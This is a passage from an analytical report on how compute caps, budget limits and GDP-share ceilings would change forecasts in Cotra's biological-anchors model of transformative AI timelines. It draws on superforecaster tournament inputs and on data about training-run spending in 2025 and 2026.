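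*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, defines the systems it would ban by their capabilities, such as matching human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The official summary gives no FLOP figure. An effective ban of this kind could prevent TAI without changing the model's output, which is only the probability that someone can afford the compute. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules, and the analyst could enter that pause as a temporary freeze.

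Other bills before Congress concentrate on release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act goes furthest on release by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, while the FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would combine a power to block models with a legal duty of care for AI companies. An earlier House bill called only for independent audits and transparency reports from large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

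The default assumption for all of these bills is that they don't change affordable compute. A power to block releases could slow growth in spending, because a company that can't sell a model may have less money for the next one, but the analyst would have to estimate that lost revenue separately.

A law that includes a FLOP figure doesn't necessarily cap compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes thresholds in the European Union's AI Act, in a US executive order that President Trump later revoked, and in a California bill that the governor vetoed. These thresholds are used to identify models that need reporting, testing or other scrutiny, based on their training compute. Developers may exceed them if they meet the requirements, so the thresholds reduce compute only by what developers spend on compliance.

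### National limits and the largest budget

The model has one frontier spender and no countries or competing companies. A national limit therefore changes the forecast only if it lowers the largest budget still available to anyone. An analyst can allow for this by estimating what each major developer could afford under the limits that apply to it, then using the highest figure for each year.

Suppose the United States imposes the FLOP cap from the earlier example in 2030, and a developer in a country with no cap always has a tenth of the compute of the unrestricted leader. The foreign developer passes the American limit after about 3.7 years. From then on, the cap reduces the compute of the world's leading developer by one OOM, however strict the cap is. The probability for 2050 is about 40%, compared with 15% under a global cap and 48% with no cap.

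Estimates of the actual gap between countries are small. AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, and thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because Chinese companies learn from American models and algorithms, and a halt would leave them less to copy. Gan also estimates that the follower would catch up in 12 months, but this is not independent evidence, because the calibration takes both the lead and the catch-up time from AI Futures Project. Gan's estimate is more useful for showing how the catch-up time depends on compute. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months.

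AI Futures Project concludes that domestic limits can cause a delay of at most a year or so. In Cotra's model, a year's delay before 2042 corresponds to losing 0.37 orders of magnitude of effective compute. If the analyst enters an American FLOP cap as though it applied worldwide, the model could show a delay of decades for a policy whose supporters expect about one year. But using only the foreign developer's budget would leave out the progress that developer loses when there is less to copy.

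Government action can also make the largest budget bigger. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that the United States could do a training run of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, instead of the end of the decade, if it pooled compute in one national project. This is more than 200 times what the template allows for 2027. A treaty that closed private projects and created a joint one could bring forward the year in which someone can afford to train TAI, even though every private developer would have less compute.

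### Evasion

Everyone in the model obeys the rules. In practice, developers might hide data centres, move to another country or divide the work so that no single run exceeds the limit. They might also exploit the way a training run is defined. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and most estimates count only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which an AI model learns from a large body of data. The EU's AI Act also counts later fine-tuning and the production of artificial training data. If a cap covered only pre-training, developers could move more of the work into later stages.

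An analyst can represent evasion by raising the cap. If the most successful evader can use three times the legal limit, the cap rises by 0.5 OOM. This margin should probably grow over time, since cheaper hardware lets more people afford an illegal run. In the earlier example, the cost of exceeding the FLOP cap falls from $5.7 billion in 2030, which very few organisations could spend on a training run, to $22 million in 2050, which a great many could.

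### What happens when a limit ends

If a FLOP cap applies from 2030 to 2035 and then ends, the formula given earlier immediately returns affordable compute to its unrestricted path, a jump of more than twentyfold. The forecast for 2036 is the same as if there had never been a cap.

This assumption may be nearly right if the policy limited training but left developers free to keep buying chips. Gan assumes that installed compute doubles every six months even during a pause, so developers have far more when they resume. AI Futures Project calls such unused compute "dry tinder", because it could make progress very fast once an agreement collapsed. The assumption is much worse for a quota on chips or a moratorium on data centres, since developers would still have to build the missing capacity.

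For policies that stop construction, the analyst can limit how fast compute grows afterwards. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the compute used for notable and frontier models grew by four to five times a year between 2010 and May 2024. A five-year freeze would leave developers 1.35 OOM behind the unrestricted baseline. If their compute can then grow by four times a year again, or 0.6 OOM, they would close the gap by 0.33 OOM a year and catch up in about four years.

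A pause also stops research, and extra compute makes up for only some of the lost time. In Gan's model, it takes 18 months at full speed to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a lab that pauses for a year resumes twice as fast. A twelve-month pause at the start of this period would therefore delay the arrival of the more capable AI by about five months, and the same pause begun three months before the end would delay it by more than ten months. In Cotra's model, there would be no delay once compute had returned to its old path.

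### Whether a limit on chips could last

Matthew Barnett thought governments could enforce a limit on compute. If AI progress depends on large amounts of computation, as Cotra assumes, it also depends on chip factories, which cost billions of dollars and which a dedicated international task force could hardly overlook. Barnett added that a limit on manufacturing one technology would have more precedent than the lockdowns of 2020, when governments confined about half the world's population to their homes.

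Barnett also considered the objection that countries would race to build advanced AI because the first to succeed would gain an overwhelming advantage, and found it plausible but too pessimistic about international cooperation. People had made the same argument about nuclear weapons, and Bertrand Russell concluded from it that only a world government could stop nations from developing and using them. Barnett thought this prediction did not come true.

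A commenter in the thread argued that people would demand regulation only when it was far too late, because they play down each new AI achievement. The commenter thought it was lucky that the bombing of Hiroshima had served as a warning before many countries had nuclear weapons or reactors. The commenter also blamed political polarisation for how quickly the response to COVID-19 had faded, and doubted that governments would restrict a technology they wanted for themselves. Barnett answered that polarisation was an unlikely cause, since the pandemic response had faded in every country except China, and that rules on manufacturing have probably lasted longer. Barnett was predicting that people would try to regulate AI, not recommending it, and was pessimistic about heavy-handed regulation.

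The demand for limits did come earlier than forecast in the reply. AI Futures Project reports that in 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. But the bills in Congress mostly concern testing and release. Of the bills described here, only the Sanders and Casar bill mentions the supply of chips, in naming export controls as one tool of foreign policy. So Barnett's argument that chip factories are easy to control lends little support to the measures Congress is considering.

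In the model, the disagreement is about whether a limit would start in time and how long it would last. An analyst who is unsure can weight the restricted and baseline runs by the chance that the policy takes effect and holds. For the global FLOP cap that starts in 2030, even odds would give a probability of about 32% by 2050, halfway between 15% in the restricted run and 48% in the baseline.

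## Lowering the path of spending on training runs

To represent a limit on training budgets, an analyst would lower Cotra's spending path, which rises from $1 billion in 2025 to about $100 billion in 2040. The closest published substitute for this adjustment is a run of the model that uses the inputs of the tournament's superforecasters, who expected far less spending than Cotra.

### Cotra's reasons for the path

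AlphaStar cost about $1 million, so reaching a $1 billion run by 2025 required spending to double ten times, or about once every six months. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes Cotra's reasons for thinking this plausible. Spending had recently been growing at about that pace, and companies such as Google could afford it. Several companies were also excited enough about deep learning to budget a few hundred million dollars for a run that produced only promising research. Cotra also suspected that someone had already trained an unreleased model with two to eight times the compute of AlphaStar.

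To estimate spending in 2040, Cotra asked how much a company would spend if it had already paid for a $1 billion run and had a chance to train a transformative model. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion in cash, and Amazon and Facebook each had more than $50 billion. Large technology companies were worth about ten times their cash, or close to $1 trillion. Cotra guessed that one of them could borrow 10% to 50% of its market value for such a project, which would add $100 billion to $500 billion. These companies would also grow as a share of the economy if AI kept improving. Cotra concluded that by 2040 one company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on the whole project.

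Only part of that money would pay for the final training run. The rest would go on salaries, data and smaller experiments. Cotra estimated that the whole project would cost two to ten times as much as the final run's compute. If it cost five times as much, a $500 billion project would include $100 billion for the run.

Companies began borrowing on this scale well before 2040. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt financing a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Cotra had imagined a company borrowing against its own market value, but in Anthropic's case separate companies borrow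 the money to buy chips or build data centres, and repay it with the income from long leases. Broadcom and Google, which profit from the deployment, have agreed to cover part of the lenders' losses if the payments stop. Cotra seems to have been right that lenders would pay for a great deal of compute, although Anthropic won't use all of it for training, let alone for a single run.

The ratio between a project and its final run also looks reasonable, if a little low. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which about 10% went to the final runs of released models. The share was 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. Total spending on research compute was therefore four to ten times the cost of the final runs, before any salaries.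 These figures cover all of a company's research compute in a year, whereas Cotra's ratio is for one project. For individual models, *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) assumes that development takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run.

A limit on the cost of a whole project is two to ten times as strict as the same limit on its final training run, so an analyst modeling a whole-project limit should lower the spending path by a further 0.3 to 1 order of magnitude.

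### The tournament forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on existential risk. They discussed the questions in teams and gave a range of percentiles for each quantity. Three questions were about quantities similar to inputs in Cotra's model, and 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each one.

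One question was how much the compute for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Another was what the lowest price of computing power would be on the same dates. The third was how much more efficiently developers would be able to train an image classifier by 2024 and 2030, compared with AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. The institute calculated growth rates from the group's median answers and entered them in a copy of Cotra's spreadsheet.

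| | Cotra | Superforecasters, median | Most aggressive | Most conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run at the start | $1 billion | $35 million | $70 million | $10 million |
| Spending doubles every | 2 years at first | 8.4 years | 6.7 years | 11.2 years |
| FLOP per dollar at the start | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 3.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| Price of compute halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 2.6 years | 7.5 years |
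| Compute required halves every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | 1.5 years | 3.4 years |
| Probability by 2030 | 8% | 3% | 6% | 1% |
| Probability by 2050 | 46% | 20% | 32% | 7% |
| Probability by 2100 | 78% | 60% | 71% | 31% |
| Median date | 2050 | about 2090 | about 2065 | after 2100 |

The institute used the superforecasters' forecasts for 2024 as the starting values for 2025. With the median inputs, the probability of transformative AI by 2050 falls by 26 percentage points and the median date becomes about forty years later.

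The last two columns combine the superforecasters' 5th and 95th percentile forecasts to give the highest and lowest probabilities. The institute treats the range from 7% to 32% as a 90% confidence interval around the median result. The range is probably wider than a 90% interval, because its ends require all the inputs to be extreme in the same direction at once. If the inputs vary at least partly independently, they should all be that extreme less than 10% of the time.

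The tournament questions don't match Cotra's inputs exactly. Participants forecast the retail price of chips, but large companies pay less. The institute also had to extrapolate from six years of forecasts about image classification to a rate of algorithmic progress for the rest of the century. Cotra expects progress on such narrow tasks to be faster than progress towards TAI. When the institute lengthened the halving time from 1.6 to 2.7 years to allow for this, the results changed little.

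A constant growth rate also simplifies what the superforecasters expected. Spending that starts at $35 million and doubles every 8.4 years reaches $53 million in 2030, but their median forecast for that year was $100 million, according to a comment in a later discussion of the results. They apparently expected fairly quick growth until 2030 and very little afterwards, so the run is less reliable for 2030 than for 2050.

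The experts' individual forecasts were about an order of magnitude closer to Cotra's, but generally produced similar results in the model. The exception was their most aggressive set, which gave 51% by 2050. Only 14 to 21 experts answered these questions, and most specialised in something other than AI.

The superforecasters' own forecast of TAI is separate from these results. With their median inputs, the model gives a probability of about 35% by 2070. When the institute asked them directly, in a survey after the tournament, their median answer was 3.75%. The survey defined TAI as growth of more than 15% in the world economy in one year, but that definition is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The superforecasters probably didn't accept Cotra's requirements distribution, or didn't think TAI would follow once someone could afford the compute.

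### How much of the difference comes from spending

The institute changed spending, hardware and algorithms at once, so its results don't show what lower spending would do by itself. The simplified model can separate their effects. In the superforecasters' run, spending doubles only three times in 25 years and reaches about $275 million in 2050. The baseline reaches $510 billion, which is 3.3 OOM higher. FLOP per dollar starts higher than in Cotra's template but grows more slowly, and ends up 0.9 OOM lower. Together, these changes reduce affordable compute by 4.2 OOM.

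| Inputs taken from the superforecasters | Change in compute in 2050 (OOM) | Probability by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0 | 48% |
| Starting cost of the largest run only | −0.4 | 44% |
| Doubling time of spending only | −1.8 | 33% |
| Both spending inputs | −3.3 | 22% |
| Both hardware inputs | −0.9 | 40% |
| Algorithmic progress only | 0 to +2.2, depending on the hypothesis | 53% |
| All of the above | −4.2, plus the algorithmic gain | 18% |

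Lower spending accounts for most of the fall, and the doubling time of spending matters more than the starting cost. The institute also found that this doubling time contributed most to the difference, followed by the price halving time. Faster algorithmic progress makes up for little of the lost compute. The lifetime and short-horizon hypotheses contribute most of the remaining probability, and under them algorithms reach their maximum gain before 2050 even at Cotra's slower rate.

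A lower starting cost removes 0.4 OOM and slower growth in spending removes 1.8, but together they remove 3.3 because of the GDP ceiling. If the largest run starts at $35 million but its cost still doubles every two years, it reaches about $200 billion by 2050. This is not far below the ceiling, so the lower start has lost most of its effect. When spending also grows slowly, it never comes near the ceiling, and the lower start has its full effect. Testing the inputs one at a time and adding the results would therefore underestimate the combined loss by about 1 OOM.

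The gap in affordable compute narrows from 4.2 OOM in 2050 to 2.8 OOM in 2100. The baseline has reached its limits on spending and FLOP per dollar by then, while with the superforecasters' growth rates, both keep rising. This helps explain why the published probabilities are closer in relative terms in 2100, at 60% and 78%, than in 2050, when the lower is less than half the higher.

### Reading the run as a budget limit

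A budget limit wouldn't directly change the price of chips or the quality of algorithms, so the relevant run of the simplified model changes only spending. It gives a 22% probability by 2050 and reaches the baseline's 2050 probability in about 2067, a delay of 17 years. With all the superforecasters' inputs, the model reaches that probability in about 2083, so spending accounts for roughly half of the delay. Citing the published forty-year delay as the effect of a budget limit would exaggerate that effect considerably.

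To reproduce the superforecasters' path, a government would have to limit the largest training run to $35 million in 2025 and raise the limit by 8.6% a year after inflation. The limit would be $53 million in 2030, $121 million in 2040 and $275 million in 2050. Only the 2050 limit affects the 2050 result. A flat limit of $275 million would also give 22% in that year, even if it started in 2049, because the model's result for a given year doesn't depend on how much compute developers had in earlier years. After 2050 the flat limit would be stricter, since the superforecasters' path keeps rising, to $17 billion in 2100.

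The law would also have to define the cost of a run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, cost $40 million, counting electricity and the value that the chips lost during training. The hardware cost about $800 million to buy. Cotra's prices are based on renting chips, so the $40 million figure should be compared with the spending path. If a law counted the purchase price instead, a $40 million limit would have allowed only a twentieth as many chips for a run of the same length.

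The superforecasters' low expectations are not evidence that such a limit would work. They were predicting what companies would choose to spend, mostly on the basis of weak demand. Training costs seemed to have stayed at around $10 million for several years. Technology companies were cutting budgets, developers were short of text to train on, and cheaper chips and better algorithms might offset the cost of larger models. If companies don't want to spend more than $121 million on a run in 2040, a limit at that level would not change what they spend.

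A limit matters only if companies want to exceed it. In Cotra's baseline they would want to spend $181 billion in 2040, 1,500 times as much as the limit allows. They would have an enormous incentive to evade the law or get it repealed, and the tournament provides no evidence on whether a government could withstand that pressure.

Some tournament participants expected developers to build systems from separately trained parts, so that each experiment stays small while total spending rises. A limit on individual runs would encourage this approach, because it gives developers a way round the limit. The model's estimate of affordable compute would then be very low, although developers as a whole might be using a great deal.

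### Spending on training runs up to 2026

The superforecasters finished forecasting on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and cost $40 million, more than the $35 million they had forecast for the end of 2024. Cottier and colleagues find that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. If that trend continued, the largest publicly announced run would cost $1 billion by the start of 2027.

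The largest known training run of 2025 produced xAI's model Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips and cost $490 million, though the estimate is quite uncertain because it relies on vague public statements by xAI. That cost is about $400 million in 2020 dollars, so Cotra's forecast of $1 billion was about 2.5 times too high and the superforecasters' forecast of $35 million was about 11 times too low.

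Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's cost estimates up to July 2026. The most expensive known run still cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4. A tenfold rise in a little over three years means spending doubled about once a year, twice as fast as in Cotra's baseline. The true figure could be higher, because Epoch AI has limited data on the training compute of closed models after early 2025.

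| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest run, Cotra's baseline | $1 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Largest run, superforecasters' median | $35 million | $38 million |
| Largest known run | about $490 million | hundreds of millions (to July) |
| OpenAI's total compute bill | $16 billion | $50 billion (planned) |

The last row shows how easily an analyst could enter a company's total compute spending instead of the cost of one run. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives both figures for OpenAI, and they cover research, training and serving customers. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's compute spending at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. News reports tend to give totals like these because companies rarely disclose the cost of a single run. Entering $50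 billion as the cost of the largest run in 2026 would put the model 1.5 OOM above the baseline, and a restriction would then appear to remove compute that nobody was going to use in one run.

Cotra's baseline is more accurate for compute than for spending. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the template gives 4 × 10²⁶ for 2025. Cotra expected developers to spend more than they did, but each dollar bought more computation than the template assumed, so the two errors nearly cancelled. This is a good reason to correct spending and hardware together. Correcting only spending would make the 2025 baseline too low, while correcting only hardware, using Cotra's revised figure of 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, would make it almost eight times too high.

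The correction to spending makes no difference for 2050. If the largest run costs $400 million in 2025 and the cost then doubles every two years, spending reaches the GDP ceiling in 2045 instead of 2042. The correction lowers compute in 2030 by 0.4 OOM and the probability by about one percentage point. It has a larger effect on what a policy would require. A law that put developers on the superforecasters' path in 2027 would allow about $41 million for the largest run, so companies would have to cut spending on their biggest runs by about 90%. The same law would have required no cut if the superforecasters had been right.

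### Hadshar's choice between the two sets of forecasts

Rose Hadshar, who wrote the comparison with the institute, later assessed which forecasts were more plausible. Hadshar warned that the assessment was a subjective judgement of the arguments, not independent research, and that working for the institute might have biased it.

Hadshar mostly sided with Cotra on spending. The superforecasters' near-term figures already looked so wrong that she was inclined to ignore their long-term growth rate as well. But she thought Cotra's path was closer to an upper bound than to a middle estimate, because it assumes companies can clearly see a chance to build a transformative model. She chose a $650 million run in 2025, halfway between Cotra's conservative figure and her main one, and a doubling time of three years. The $650 million turned out closer to the cost of Grok 4 than either original forecast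 was.

With her inputs, the model gives a 53% probability by 2050, higher than Cotra's 46% despite lower spending, because she changed other inputs too. Her spending path reaches about $210 billion by 2050, which removes 0.4 OOM compared with the baseline. She also used a much lower starting price for compute, based on newer data. This adds about 1.1 OOM by 2050, even though her price halving time of 2.6 years is slightly longer than Cotra's. She assumed faster algorithmic progress as well.

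Hadshar didn't adopt 53% as her own forecast, partly because she hadn't examined the compute requirements, which the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo considers far more important than any of these inputs.

### Slower growth without a policy

Spending may slow down even if no government restricts it. Epoch AI argues that investors won't pay for a thousandfold increase in compute all at once. They are more likely to fund a tenfold increase, wait to see what the resulting models earn, and then decide on the next one. The wait gets longer as the projects get bigger:

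| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Build a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute at the time, and that amount was growing by a factor of 2.2 each year. At that rate it would have reached $1 trillion in about 2030, but the longer lead times delay this to about 2035.

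The argument applies to a company's whole stock of compute, not to its largest runs alone. Epoch AI thinks that developers could keep increasing the compute of those runs fivefold each year for another year or two by giving them a larger share of that stock. Companies can also shorten lead times, as xAI did when it built its Colossus data centre in 122 days. Epoch AI still expects a slowdown, but accepts that the effect could be smaller than its main estimate.

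Spending on compute shows little sign of slowing so far. OpenAI planned to triple its spending in 2026, which is faster than the growth rate Epoch AI started from, and Anthropic's spending is growing faster still. However, the two companies may be approaching a limit on the supply of compute. According to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, they could grow faster than the industry because they used only 15% to 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, they will use about 80% of it within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry builds, and the industry is already investing close to $1 trillion a year.

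Neither argument implies a path close to the superforecasters'. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes about six doublings. If that takes ten years instead of five, spending doubles every 20 months, which is still slightly faster than in Cotra's baseline. The baseline already assumes that growth will slow from its recent pace, so an analyst would need a reason to expect a larger effect before lowering it further to account for lead times.

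Someone who does expect a larger effect should slow the growth of spending in the baseline run as well as in the restricted one. For example, if spending doubled only every three years without any policy, the largest unrestricted training run in 2040 would cost $32 billion instead of $181 billion, and the baseline probability would be 23% instead of 28%. Under the previous section's cap of $5.7 billion, the probability is 18% either way, so the cap's effect in 2040 falls from ten percentage points to five.

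## Lowering the maximum share of GDP

An analyst can represent some policies by lowering the maximum share of GDP that spending can reach, which is 1% by default, instead of slowing the growth of spending. Lowering the maximum takes effect later than slowing growth, but the effect lasts longer.

### Where the 1% comes from

Forecasts of training costs need some limit, because a fast enough trend soon outgrows the economy. *AI and Compute*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), extrapolated the growth in training compute and found that a leading model would cost more than US GDP by June 2026. Even if compute per dollar doubled every two years, this would happen by May 2027. As of July 2026, the most expensive known training run had cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

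Cotra based the limit on two American megaprojects. The Manhattan Project cost about 1.7% of a year's GDP over five years, and the Apollo programme cost about 3.6% over its four peak years, according to the passage quoted in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. The yearly averages are 0.34% and 0.9%. Cotra expected transformative AI to be worth more than either project, and supposed that a country might spend 1% of GDP a year on it for five years. The whole project would then cost 5% of a year's GDP. If a fifth of that paid for the final training run, the run would cost 1% of a year's GDP.

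Relative to the economy, a project that spent 1% of GDP would be about 1.4 times as expensive as Apollo and three times as expensive as the Manhattan Project. Matching Apollo instead would lower the ceiling to about 0.7%, and matching the Manhattan Project would lower it to 0.34%. Epoch AI gives peak-year costs of 0.8% of GDP for Apollo and 0.4% for the Manhattan Project. Choosing a different figure from among these changes the ceiling by at most half an order of magnitude (OOM).

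According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, a 2018 analysis by Carey had already assumed a megaproject costing 1% of US GDP, and estimated that the trend in training compute could continue for another 3.5 to 10 years. Matthew Barnett points out in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* that Cotra spent relatively little time on the spending forecast.

Hadshar agreed that a run was unlikely to cost more than 1% of GDP, but considered this an upper bound and would have chosen a lower figure as a middle estimate. Governments might never get involved on that scale, and a private company could spend that much only if wealth became far more concentrated. One argument in the tournament was that the ceiling could instead rise without limit if AI enlarged the economy enough or became useful enough for AI research.

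Hadshar's objection matters for a policy estimate because the effect of a limit depends on the maximum share of GDP developers would have spent without it. A law that limits runs to 0.1% of GDP removes one OOM if developers would otherwise have spent up to 1%, but only about half an OOM if they would have stopped at 0.3%.

### A share of national or world output

In an online discussion of the draft, a commenter asked why the ceiling depended on one country's GDP, since multinational companies might do the spending and their fortunes depend more on the world economy. The commenter thought using world GDP would raise the ceiling about fourfold.

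Cotra considered using world output, with a smaller percentage because coordination would probably be weaker across the world than within a nation. She kept national GDP because it offered more historical comparisons, but said she was quite uncertain about the choice. With a ceiling four times as high, spending in the simplified model would reach it in late 2046, and the probability by 2050 would be 52% instead of 48%.

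Cotra also suggested an alternative to the megaproject comparison. An analyst could use estimates of the economic value of a transformative model, the share of it that the developer would capture, and the size of the leading company to calculate how much a rational company would invest. The commenter replied that spending could exceed that amount if the money came from a budget for philanthropy or exploration. Cotra thought companies were more likely to spend too little, because they might be unable to raise enough capital.

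### When the ceiling takes effect

Lowering the ceiling changes nothing until spending reaches the new limit. If the largest run costs $1 billion in 2025 and the cost doubles every two years, the dates are:

| Ceiling | Limit in 2025 | Spending reaches the limit in | Limit in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of GDP | $243 billion | 2042 | $510 billion |
| 0.1% | $24 billion | 2035 | $51 billion |
| 0.01% | $2.4 billion | late 2027 | $5.1 billion |

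With the smooth spending curve described earlier, the effect begins somewhat sooner, and lowering the maximum share from 1% to 0.1% removes about a quarter of an OOM by 2035.

The dates depend heavily on the spending path. If spending started from the roughly $400 million that Grok 4 cost in 2020 dollars and had the same doubling time, it would not reach 0.1% of GDP until 2038. If it instead kept doubling every year, as it has recently, it would reach 0.1% in about 2031 and 1% in about 2035. On Hadshar's slower path, spending does not reach 1% until 2054, so her doubts about the ceiling do not affect her probability for 2050.

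In the tournament run, spending never reaches the ceiling of 1% of GDP this century. The largest training run costs $17 billion in 2100, when the ceiling is $2.2 trillion. Even a ceiling of 0.01%, or $22 billion, would have no effect. An analyst who tested a lower ceiling with only the superforecasters' inputs could wrongly conclude that it never matters.

### Cutting the ceiling to 0.1% and 0.01%

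If a policy lowers the ceiling from 1% of GDP to 0.1%, restricted spending grows only as fast as GDP from 2035. Baseline spending keeps doubling every two years, so the gap widens by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year until 2042, when baseline spending reaches the 1% ceiling. The gap then stays at one order of magnitude for as long as the policy lasts, because both ceilings rise with GDP.

After 2042, effective compute grows by about 0.23 OOM a year, with hardware and algorithms still improving and GDP still growing at their baseline rates. Dividing the lost OOM by this rate gives a delay of about 4.3 years. The delay is shorter for levels that developers would have reached before 2042, because the gap from the baseline is still growing then. For example, they reach the baseline's 2040 level 2.9 years late.

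A ceiling of 0.01% removes two OOM, and the same division gives 8.6 years. The simplified model gives these probabilities:

| | Ceiling of 1% | Ceiling of 0.1% | Ceiling of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 8% | 8% | 7% |
| By 2040 | 28% | 23% | 17% |
| By 2050 | 48% | 40% | 32% |
| By 2100 | 80% | 75% | 69% |
| Year in which it reaches 50% | 2051 | 2056 | 2063 |

Each tenfold cut lowers the 2050 probability by about eight percentage points, but the second cut adds more delay than the first. With a ceiling of 0.01%, the model reaches the baseline's 2050 probability about 11 years late, rather than 8.6, because algorithmic gains run out under several hypotheses while developers are still catching up.

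### Roger's two spending limits

In *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines*, a much shorter version of Cotra's argument, Fabien Roger compares two limits on spending. Roger multiplies the share of GDP that developers spend on the largest run by the FLOP that this share buys, then compares the product with several ranges of required compute instead of calculating a probability.

Spending starts at about $10 million in 2020, for OpenAI's language model GPT-3, and grows towards a maximum of either $1 billion or $100 billion. The higher figure is about a thousandth of world output, or half of Cotra's ceiling for 2020. Roger thinks spending is unlikely to go higher unless developers have built human-level AI or are about to. Unlike Cotra's ceiling, Roger's maximum affects spending from the start. Roger fixes the initial cost and growth rate, and growth fades as spending nears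 the maximum. It therefore fades faster when the maximum is lower.

Roger combines the two maximums with four scenarios for the price of compute, which starts at 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. Three of them include 3% economic growth, because a fixed share of a larger economy buys more compute. Roger's assumptions imply roughly these totals for 2100, by which time spending is at or near its maximum:

| Price of compute | FLOP with a $1 billion maximum | FLOP with a $100 billion maximum |
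|---|---|---|
| Keeps falling at the current rate | 10³⁶ | 10³⁸ |
| Slows very gradually, to 5% of the current rate by 2200 | 10³² | 10³⁴ |
| Slows to 5% of the current rate by 2050 | 10²⁸ | 10³⁰ |
| Slows to 5% of the current rate by 2030, with no economic growth | 10²⁶ | 10²⁸ |

Roger estimates that a human brain uses 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP as it develops to adulthood. Finding a design as good as the human genome might take far more, so Roger also gives three ranges for repeating part of evolution. A thousand generations of 10,000 individuals would take 10³¹ to 10³⁵ FLOP, 100,000 generations of a million would take 10³⁵ to 10³⁹, and a million generations of a billion would take 10³⁹ to 10⁴³.

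All eight totals exceed the compute of one lifetime. Roger concludes that developers could already afford that amount without spending more, if they had a program as efficient as the genome. For the evolution ranges, the price of compute matters much more than the maximum share of GDP. The price moves the totals by about ten OOM, while raising the maximum a hundredfold moves them by only two and never takes them into a different range. Roger considers it somewhat likely that developers could match even evolution's inefficient search this century if the price keeps falling at its current rate.

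The maximum can still change the date by many years. If the price keeps falling at its current rate, compute eventually grows by 0.13 OOM a year, and developers with the lower maximum reach a given level about 15 years after those with the higher one. This delay of 7.5 years per OOM is longer than the 4.3 in the example above because Roger leaves out algorithmic progress. He assumes that algorithms will be about as efficient as nature by the time developers have enough compute, so adding further progress would count the same improvement twice. Cotra told him that this was reasonable. Without probabilities for the ranges, however, we can't use the comparison to estimate how many percentage points a lower maximum would remove.

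### AI investment in 2026

The AI industry as a whole already invests more than 1% of US GDP. *Just how much are we spending on AI?* puts spending on AI infrastructure at $500 billion, or 1.6% of GDP, compared with 0.9% for the Manhattan Project, 0.7% for Apollo and 6% for the railways at their peak in 1870. The 2026 total of close to $1 trillion is about 3% of US GDP, although some of that money goes to projects in other countries.

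The cost of a single training run is much lower:

| | Amount | Relative to US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| AI industry's investment, 2026 | close to $1 trillion | about 3% |
| OpenAI's planned spending on compute, 2026 | $50 billion | 0.16% |
| Largest known training run of 2025 | about $490 million | 0.0016% |

Many companies share the industry's compute. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the development of advanced AI, projected that the two or three largest developers would have a 15% to 20% share. Each developer also uses most of its share to serve customers and run experiments. Epoch AI estimates that pooling American compute in one national project would make the largest project only four to five times bigger, which would not close the gap.

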